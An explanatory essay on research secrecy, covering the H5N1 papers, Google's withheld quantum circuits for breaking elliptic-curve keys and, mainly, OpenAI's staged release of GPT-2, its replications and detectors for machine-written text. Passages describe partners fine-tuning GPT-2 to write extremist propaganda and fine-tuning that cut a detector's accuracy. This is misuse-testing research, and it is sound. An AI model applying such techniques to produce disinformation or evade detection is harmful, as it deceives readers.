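In the autumn of 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted papers, to *Science* and *Nature* respectively, on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts, how the groups should communicate their results.

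According to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board unanimously recommended on 20 December that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought the conclusions would alert health officials to the threat, while the details could help a hostile person or government cause a pandemic. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," the board's chair, Paul Keim, told Scientific American in *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The health department passed the recommendation on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The researchers agreed reluctantly, according to a *National Journal* report by Maggie Fox that the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011) excerpted.

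The board's plan had a weakness that Kaminsky's did not, because it withheld details that laboratories monitoring flu viruses in nature could use to recognise dangerous changes early. The government accepted this and said it was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. Szilard's 1939 plan had included a similar arrangement.

On 20 January 2012 the authors and other H5N1 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments to allow time for international discussion. The journals also deferred publication. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security and agreed that removing details was not viable, because nobody had a practical way to choose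 who should receive those details, deliver them to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details because the methods were not new.

The Geneva group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public, and it wanted the pause to continue until then. The researchers whose papers were at stake took part, which may have made this outcome more likely. But the practical objections did not depend on who raised them, and the American board had not solved them either.

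At the end of March the board examined revised versions of both papers, along with unpublished data and security information. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of it soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a new, highly transmissible virus before it had spread. The majority thought the findings were directly useful for surveillance and did not appear to enable immediate misuse. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority. Both journals published the papers, and *Science* devoted a whole issue to the virus and made it free to read, as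 emptywheel noted.

The recommendation had held for four months. In March the board was still urging the government to build a secure way to share sensitive results, so most of the health laboratories that might have used the details had waited for them like everyone else.

### Google's proof without the circuits

Kaminsky's critics had complained that they had to take his word for the danger. In 2026 Google's quantum computing group tried to avoid this problem. Its result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin and many other systems use for digital signatures. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the matching public key. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one, so researchers estimate what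 it would need.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that an attack would require either 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Qubits are a quantum computer's units of memory, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long it must run. With error correction included, the computer would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. After some preparation, it could find a private key in about nine minutes.

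The group published its estimates of the resources a quantum attack would need because people who overestimated them might put off moving to cryptography that resists such attacks. It withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, in case attackers used them. But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and an unsupported claim could do damage. The group therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without revealing the information behind it.

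The proof concerns point addition, the step that requires most of the computation. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and checks its answers to about 9,000 random problems. The program generates the problems from the circuit itself, so changing the circuit changes the problems, which makes it very hard to tailor a circuit to them. Other software then produces a certificate that the program ran and accepted a circuit of the stated size. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

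The certificate is only as reliable as the program behind it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, in April, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

The circuits stayed secret for two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published a complete design with code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The design needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates.

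Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement a year earlier, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalled that he at first wanted to publish openly but accepted the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise when others objected. The group had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, it had explained the key multiplication technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher worked out the connection, which makes this another case of the composition problem, with both pieces coming from the same laboratory.

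The technique had therefore been in print for four months without anyone publishing a matching circuit, and one appeared two months after the announcement. We can't tell from one case whether the announcement led to the match, but Gidney gave good reasons to think that it helped. Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it, and in a field as small as quantum computing, publicity could get a hundred times as many people working on a problem.

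Gidney also wrote that a public contest to design such circuits was a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes one contest in which more than a hundred participants worked with AI agents to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had reduced this product to 1.50 billion, about half the 2.99 billion reported for Google's circuit. The contest task was somewhat easier than a real attack, but a version of the circuit adapted for an attack still used fewer qubits and gates than Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers, so at least one person close to the original decision did not treat further progress as something to keep secret.

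Aaronson doubted from the start, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, that the secret would last. The early news of Google's decision reminded him of Frisch and Peierls, who did not publish their 1940 calculation for a uranium bomb. Security experts he respected rejected the analogy and told him that long experience favoured publication. The cases also differ in that Frisch and Peierls kept even their conclusion from the public, whereas Google announced that the attack needed fewer resources than people thought.

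### Whether the defence could be ready in time

Kaminsky's plan suited the problem because people could install a patch in minutes, and most of those who would ever install it did so within a month. The thirteen days they got were a substantial part of the time they needed, but not enough. The flu board had no comparable date to aim for, because surveillance and vaccine research continue indefinitely. A longer delay would have kept useful details from the people doing that work.

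Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, pointed to Google's own target of 2029, and Long and colleagues cited draft American standards that would disallow the vulnerable methods only after 2035. Babbush and colleagues counted more than 1.7 million bitcoins protected by an old method that leaves them exposed, and some of these may never be secured because owners who have lost their keys cannot move their coins.

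Two months made almost no difference to a transition of that length. The delay probably didn't hinder attackers either, since nobody had a machine that could run the circuits. The secret could have protected people only if it had lasted until such a machine existed. Babbush and colleagues argued that hard-to-fix flaws justify longer secrecy, and security researchers do often wait longer in such cases. But a longer wait also gives other groups more time to find the method, and Google's announcement had given them a reason to look. Gidney concluded that the benefits of the approach were negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly".

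## The staged release of GPT-2 and its replication

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it set no date for releasing the full model because it did not know when the public would be ready for it. Nobody had a defence against machine-written text comparable to Kaminsky's patch, which a server administrator could install in minutes. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

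OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2. Along with the technical paper, it released the smallest, which had 117 million parameters, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training code and dataset. In a licence, OpenAI asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly. Shevlane noted that the licence did not define "responsibly", and knew of no attempt to enforce it.

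The full model wrote remarkably well by the standards of early 2019. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and described his expedition. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried mainly about the quantity of text such a program could produce, because it could make a disinformation campaign cheaper even if a person had to discard half of what it wrote.

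### Why OpenAI held the model back

In 2018, before OpenAI had developed GPT-2, some of its staff helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing or not publish at all. Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a charter in which it said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Shevlane found no other prominent AI laboratory making this argument in public at the time.

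While GPT-2 was in development, people across OpenAI tried it out, and some became uneasy. A senior staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate false stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted them for colleagues, noting how few attempts each had taken. The colleagues found these samples more alarming than earlier ones.

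Cameron also described the decision as "a symbolic thing". OpenAI's staff expected rapid progress and thought AI researchers would badly need more cautious publishing habits within about five years. They wanted to start early, even though they knew many people would find it ridiculous.

The last consideration was Google, whose researchers published a post in January 2019 about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron took this to mean that other laboratories were about to release similar work in the usual way, and that OpenAI had to speak first if it wanted to influence how people discussed such work.

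These motives imply different tests of success. The decision could set a precedent even if copies appeared within weeks, provided that other laboratories took up the practice, but it would protect against misuse only until somebody else released an equally good model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, states that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems.

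### Picking out a dangerous advance

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They called the model nothing special and thought OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

Shevlane called the underlying difficulty the identification problem. A laboratory that delays a release must identify an ability of its model that is both risky and not already widely available. But AI research usually advances in small steps, partly because of how scientists earn credit. If fifty people spent three years on one project, each would get a small share of the credit for a single paper, so researchers prefer short projects with few authors. A new ability therefore develops over many papers, and it is hard to say which of them made it dangerous.

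Either side could cite GPT-2's test scores. One critic mocked OpenAI by pointing to the model's perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which had improved on the record only from 18.3 to 17.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On another test, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 8.6 against a previous record of 99, but the share of last words predicted correctly rose only from 59 to 63 per cent. None of these scores measures how useful GPT-2 would have been to a propagandist. Samples of GPT-2's writing were better evidence, and they had surprised people who worked with such models every day.

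Shevlane considered GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for a delayed release, because the methods were familiar but other researchers were only just becoming able to generate text of that quality. Even so, the need to show that GPT-2 added a new danger narrowed the discussion. Governments can also use language models to sift through citizens' messages, but Google's BERT, which was already public, could classify text about as well as GPT-2, so withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have achieved little. A laboratory that reasons this way will tend to ignore any danger that its model shares with earlier ones, however serious.

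Scientists also earn credit for novelty, so many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. University researchers already thought company laboratories were better at marketing their papers and got more citations than they deserved.

A laboratory can also misjudge which of a model's abilities to worry about. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, partly because it feared people would use the model for surveillance. Outsiders soon used CLIP to steer programs that generate pictures, a use OpenAI had not considered a high priority.

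### From a partial release to a staged one

In May OpenAI announced that the larger versions would follow, which it had not said in February. It called this "staged release", which means publishing a family of models over time, smallest first, while watching for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
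| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | Six-month report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Final report and a better detector |

The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts. It had originally given the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.

OpenAI based each step partly on what others could already do. In May it judged that many groups could train a model as good as the second version, so there was less point in withholding it. In August OpenAI said it would probably release the full model within a few months, unless research by its partners or misuse of the third version changed its mind.

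By November OpenAI had survey results from Cornell University. Readers had rated the credibility of articles written by the three larger of the four versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI said the small gain from the third version to the fourth made it more inclined to release the fourth. This is reasonable for a single step, but it shows how a staged release can favour continuing, because each new model looks like a small change from the last one released even if the whole series adds up to a large one.

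### Four rival models

The language model Grover appeared in late May, before OpenAI had released the two largest versions of GPT-2. A team from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had started work on it only in April. They trained it on news articles along with details such as their headlines and web addresses, so a user could supply a headline and get a matching article. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team also trained detectors to recognise the model's writing.

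Grover's makers partly deferred to OpenAI. They posted the smaller models and all the detectors, but sent the largest text generator only to researchers who asked for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online. Zellers thought the detectors were a sufficient defence and held back the largest model mainly to avoid upsetting colleagues who disagreed. But the team published its full training code, which OpenAI had not done. Grover was also better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so holding back only the models that matched GPT-2's larger sizes was a poor way to limit the risk. In September the team released the largest model too, explaining that other large models were now public.

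On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science students at Brown University, posted the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to show how easy it was to copy GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience with language models. They took Grover's code, changed the training task to match GPT-2's and left most of the settings alone. Although Grover's makers had withheld their best model, the code they released was a good substitute for the code that OpenAI was withholding.

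The students also had to rebuild the dataset. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, but they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text. Their copy was close enough that OpenGPT-2, according to Shevlane, generally scored only slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released. The dataset outlasted the model, and *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025) reported that people had downloaded it more than 4 million times by 2025.

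NVIDIA, which makes the processors that many laboratories use to train AI, published Megatron the same month. It had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. NVIDIA released the code, which split the training across many processors, but withheld the weights. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to release only the code, because code that runs on its processors helps to sell them more than free weights would. Gokaslan thought that a high school student with Megatron's code and enough money could train a similar model. Withholding the weights therefore affected only people who could not pay for the training.

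In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Users could tell it what kind of text to write, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to malicious people because it was hard to control, and CTRL largely removed that obstacle. Salesforce added a list of harms that users should avoid but admitted that the list had no legal force.

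Salesforce did not defer either, but it explained its decision. Its researchers argued that releasing CTRL would let others check their results and prepare defences. They also doubted that voluntary moratoriums could succeed, since people caught up in their own research could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Shevlane found it arguably circular for researchers to defend their own release this way. Before releasing CTRL, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities. The partnership's staff gave the researchers a list of questions but did not recommend release, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

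### What a copy cost

Estimates of the cost of copying GPT-2 differ by a factor of fifty, mostly because they measure different things. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of computing, which Google gave them free, and quoted that figure in the first version of their post. They soon removed it as misleading. They had trained ten models with different settings, and the first had turned out to be the best, so most of the computing had gone to waste.

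They estimated in their post that a single run with their code would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that someone could do it for under $10,000 by skipping the experiments and waiting more than a month for the training to finish. Salesforce's researchers estimated that GPT-2 itself had cost $250,000 to train.

The lowest figure is for a run that Gokaslan had not carried out, and it assumes that the first attempt works. The students' first attempt did work, but they had borrowed settings from Grover that another team had already tested. Someone starting in February without Grover's code would probably have paid for some failed runs. A government or a large company could still have afforded any of these sums.

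The cost of copying GPT-2 fell quickly afterwards. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a program that could train the smallest version on one server in an hour and a half. OpenAI had released that version on the first day, but the larger ones had also become much cheaper to copy.

### How long the public waited

The release dates help explain Shevlane's estimate that a malicious user had to wait about four to seven months for a comparable model. Grover came out nearly four months after GPT-2's announcement, and an impostor with a plausible name could probably have obtained the largest version by email. A skilled attacker might also have recovered the text generator from the public detector, since the team had built the detector by adapting the generator. By September, seven months after the announcement, CTRL and the largest Grover were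 freely available.

The best single estimate of the delay is probably six months, the time until OpenGPT-2 appeared. Shevlane described it as the first model with performance roughly equal to GPT-2's whose weights anyone could easily download. Someone who wanted only to produce fake news could have done so sooner with Grover.

OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, and for the last eleven weeks the public could already get such a model elsewhere. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Keeping to the plan provided that example but can have done little to prevent misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that the rival models had contributed to the decision to publish.

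OpenGPT-2 may have shortened the wait by less than these dates suggest. OpenAI had released its third version two days earlier, and the Cornell readers found that version's articles almost as credible as the full model's. Most of the practical restriction would therefore have ended in August even without the Brown students.

Laboratories with money and expertise did not have to wait as long. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-sized copy. The six-month delay therefore applied to people who could run a model but not train one. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that the staged release had mainly affected malicious users with low or moderate skills and resources.

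### The companies that held back

The wait would have been shorter if every group with a copy had released it. Hugging Face, which strongly supported open publication, trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement and said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from OpenAI, and that the company expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs thought the risk was exaggerated but deferred to OpenAI out of respect and released only a version with 345 million parameters. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detecting machine-written text and did not release it.

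Some companies withheld models or code for other reasons or after the GPT-2 episode was over. In July 2019 Facebook declined to publish the code of a poker program, Pluribus, because people might have used it to cheat online. In January 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, citing safety and bias. The next month Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model but did not release its weights. Cameron attributed this to concern about generated text. Microsoft released another chatbot without a small piece of code needed to produce replies, but replacements were easy to find.

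Few of these companies seem to have held back because they agreed that GPT-2 was dangerous. Courtesy and fear of bad publicity were enough, at least while OpenAI seemed likely to publish soon, but it is less clear that they would have been enough for a delay of several years. The later cases are only modest evidence that OpenAI had set a precedent, because Shevlane could not interview the people behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook projects, and a company may have commercial reasons for keeping a large model to itself.

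In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, said the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which was very easy to replicate, but that it might give future projects an alternative to immediate publication. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

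### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. After the press coverage in February, some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by May. In November OpenAI was still finding discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had started to build tools for either. It knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and said it could not reliably observe skilled groups working for a state.

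OpenAI's partners showed that misuse was technically possible. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. Other researchers made the smallest version write convincing fake product reviews, so withholding the larger versions could not prevent that misuse.

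The lack of visible misuse before August is hard to interpret, because a successful delay would also have produced it. The months after August are more informative, because anyone could then download a comparable model, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that releasing the full model in February would have done little visible harm, although eleven weeks is a short time to look for misuse.

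Clark later reconsidered the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compared the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. According to Willison, Clark saw a big problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policies, but still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

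### Detecting machine-written text

The delay also gave researchers time to work on detection, with mixed results. In one Cornell survey, 72 per cent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. Readers often noticed mistakes but excused them because the story seemed plausible.

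Software did better, but its accuracy depended on how a user had generated the text. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule picks one. If the rule considers only the 40 most likely words, the text is unnaturally predictable, and OpenAI's simple detector could tell the full model's output from human writing 93 per cent of the time. When the rule allowed any word, accuracy fell to 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

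By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the full model's text. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged articles would be by people. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. It advised websites to also consider information such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

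### Whether withholding hurt the defenders more

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated. Zellers had made a similar argument about Grover, whose largest detector identified text from Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding the model, since researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built a better one.

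Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also makes misuse possible and that the defences could be defeated. Their experiments weakened Cohen's argument further. The 95 per cent detector was built from RoBERTa, an existing model not designed to write text, and it consistently outperformed detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Researchers mainly needed many samples of the full model's writing to train a good detector, and OpenAI could provide those without releasing the weights. In May it published roughly 250,000 samples for each version and setting.

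But samples alone were not enough to test detectors against an adversary, who can change the rule for picking words or train the model further on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of the company's detectors dropped to 76 per cent. Outside researchers could not run such tests on the largest versions without access to them, so the critics were right on this point. It is harder to say whether defenders lost more than attackers, because the delay held back both and, as Zellers accepted, a detector protects people only if websites adopt it.

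OpenAI could have reduced the harm to defensive research by giving more researchers access. It had four outside partners, at Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, and negotiated terms with each at length. Zellers's team had also asked for access, but Zellers recalled that OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights and with a fixed rule for picking words. The team wanted to study text that was harder to detect, so it built Grover instead.

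The Brown students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 as well, and they too did so without OpenAI's help. They asked OpenAI about technical details several times and got no answer. Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI had largely been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies, and blamed the custom of keeping unpublished research private. In the students' case, OpenAI could have learned a good deal by replying. It might not have talked them out of releasing the model, since they also wanted an open version that other researchers could use for comparison. But if Zellers's team had been given access to GPT-2, they would have had less reason to build Grover, and without Grover the students would have had to write much more of the training code themselves.

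## Whether public withholding attracts imitators

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wanted to copy GPT-2 largely because OpenAI had withheld it, whereas Zellers's team and the Brown students wanted to study the model. On 6 June 2019, eleven weeks before the Brown students released their model, Leahy announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He planned to release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

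### Why Leahy copied GPT-2

Leahy told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and thought of himself as a "curious hacker". He had admired OpenAI, but he attributed its decision to corporate greed and saw "a big entity that's hoarding information". He said OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, "something magical, something scary", which made copying it much cooler. He suspected the same mystique would deter established people in universities and companies.

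Leahy's account of his own motives is the clearest evidence that withholding a model can itself attract someone to copy it, although it is only one person's account. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 with the same warnings, Leahy could have downloaded it and would have had no need to copy it. But the public would also have had the model immediately, so the attention that withholding attracted could shorten the delay but could not make GPT-2 public sooner than an immediate release would have. Any further harm from that attention would come from the skills and code that copiers acquired and could use on later models.

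### Free computing from Google

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never worked with this type of model. He said the code OpenAI had released was about 80 per cent of what he needed. It defined the network's structure, so he only had to write the parts that fed in the data and trained the model.

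Leahy got his computing power from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lets researchers use Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for free. The first TPUs he received did not have enough memory for a model of GPT-2's size, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff asked him for feedback. He told them that he had been trying to make GPT-2 but would need a full "pod", a large group of linked TPUs, and they offered him one.

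He trained the model for about a week on a machine that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, and estimated that the computing was worth about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in 2026, gave the same figure for OpenAI's own training run.

Leahy suspected that somebody at Google found the project funny and wanted to see what would happen. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, had a better explanation when he called GPT-2 "really good marketing". Programmers have to tailor the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip. In early 2019 it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on TPUs than on NVIDIA's graphics processors, which required a lot of extra code. If researchers with free TPUs published models and code, companies that wanted to build on their work would find it easiest to rent TPUs from Google.

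Grover and Salesforce's CTRL also used Google's cloud, and both papers thank its staff. The Brown students used it too, after they were turned down through the website and found someone at their university who knew the head of the programme. Google's marketing therefore helped to produce all four models. Although OpenAI could influence how many people wanted to copy GPT-2, Google strongly influenced how many could afford to.

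After the attention Leahy had received, staff of the Google programme asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Gokaslan said they did not want a news story about Google "giving out lots of dangerous compute". Google still supplied the computing. A few months later, its own researchers withheld a chatbot, citing safety. In 2021 Jack Clark, who had by then left OpenAI, complained that sponsorship let Google make such models public without having to say whether it had chosen to release them.

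### How good the copy was

Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) published its perplexity, where lower is better, on three standard text datasets. On LAMBADA it scored 109 against GPT-2's 8.6, worse even than the record GPT-2 had beaten. On the other two it scored 44 against 19, and 202 against 37. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day.

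He had announced the model before testing it properly. He had let some test data mix with the training data, and the writing samples he posted came from a version only halfway through training. He wrote that he had got cold feet once he realised what he might have, and had acted rashly.

The details OpenAI left out of its paper probably account for much of the gap. Leahy had as much computing power as OpenAI, but he had to guess how it had cleaned the text, joined documents and adjusted the size of each training step. The Brown students succeeded two months later with settings borrowed from Grover. Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought Leahy got nearly everything right but used too little data. Zellers also thought another month and more money would have made the model far better. Leahy, too, believed the faults were easy to fix, and he worried that somebody could save a lot of computing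 by building a stronger model from his weights.

### The argument that changed his mind

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he announced his plan, and by the next day he had a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had published, giving examples such as the Russian disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy took the dangers more seriously but was still inclined to release the model.

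Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he worried about how laboratories would treat far more dangerous systems later. He argued that a laboratory that wanted more time would be under pressure to rush if it expected others to mock it or release a copy. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early step towards a better custom, which Leahy was about to undermine.

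Leahy changed his mind immediately. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model. He told Shevlane that dumping work on the internet as soon as it was ready, and making fun of people who did not, was "probably one of the worst systems that I can imagine".

By then he also knew how weak the model was, so he gave up little by withholding it. But he said that learning this at first made him more inclined to release it, because there was less to protect. He called the decision mostly symbolic, a show of good faith before somebody succeeded in copying something that mattered. It probably also helped that people he respected took him seriously, and he greatly admired MIRI. But Clark had treated him with the same respect without changing his decision, which suggests that Shlegeris's argument was a major reason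 he changed it.

That argument can persuade someone who does not think a particular model is dangerous, so it avoids the dispute over whether GPT-2 was a real advance. But the listener has to care about the customs of AI research, and it might have had less effect on someone who wanted to make money from a copy or simply disliked OpenAI.

Leahy announced his plan publicly, which gave others more than three weeks to object. Shlegeris said he would not have got in touch if Leahy had settled the matter privately with OpenAI. The Brown students asked OpenAI only technical questions and did not warn its policy staff of their release, so nobody there had a similar chance to persuade them against it.

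### Why companies became more cautious

OpenAI's warnings also made some groups less willing to release models. Cameron, the senior OpenAI staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, said that ten years earlier companies could present any new AI system as good news, but OpenAI had since talked about the dangers so loudly and for so long that the dangers had "entered the incentive structure". A company that released a large language model in 2019 could expect journalists to ask about fake news. At least six companies held back a model or part of one in 2019 and early 2020, though fear of bad publicity was not the only reason.

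Companies can act on such worries more easily than universities can. They have the authority to block papers, and they employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff whose job includes anticipating trouble. One doctoral student told Shevlane that a laboratory paying a researcher $200,000 a year could require them to follow its norms, while academics were spread across many institutions and countries.

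OpenAI tried to turn this caution into policy. In March 2019, its staff and the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce later consulted, invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss publication. The guests disagreed about whether laboratories should check papers for possible malicious uses. But one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major company's laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check.

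A company can use the same authority to suppress research that embarrasses it. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its standards, but many outsiders suspected that the company wanted to avoid the subject. Gebru left Google over the dispute.

The publicity therefore made companies with reputations to protect more cautious, while making the project more exciting to a student with little to lose. More groups seem to have held back because of OpenAI's announcement than to have copied GPT-2 because of it. But as the waiting-time formula shows, restraint by many companies cannot make up for one newcomer who publishes, and in this case two students ended the delay.

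### GPT-3 behind a paid interface

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model through a paid online interface, so it could set rules of use and cut off anyone who broke them.

Other companies imitated this arrangement. Cohere, a Canadian company, and AI21 Labs trained similar models and sold access to them without releasing the weights. Their rules for customers closely resembled OpenAI's. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where the company's own name mistakenly linked to OpenAI's charter.

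Leahy became a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers that began as a hobby project during the pandemic, according to Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. The group set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Leahy had come to believe that researchers without much money needed to study how such models work, because later versions could be very risky. In 2019 he had found the secrecy appealing as a challenge, but now he objected to it because it kept safety researchers from the model.

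GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Leahy said that building GPT-2 mostly meant plugging parts together, but that a model of GPT-3's size has to be split across many machines, and he could not have built one alone. Google's free TPUs were no longer enough, and by December 2020 EleutherAI was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware that large models needed if EleutherAI would work out what that was and test it. In return, EleutherAI could train its model for free and give it away. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware.

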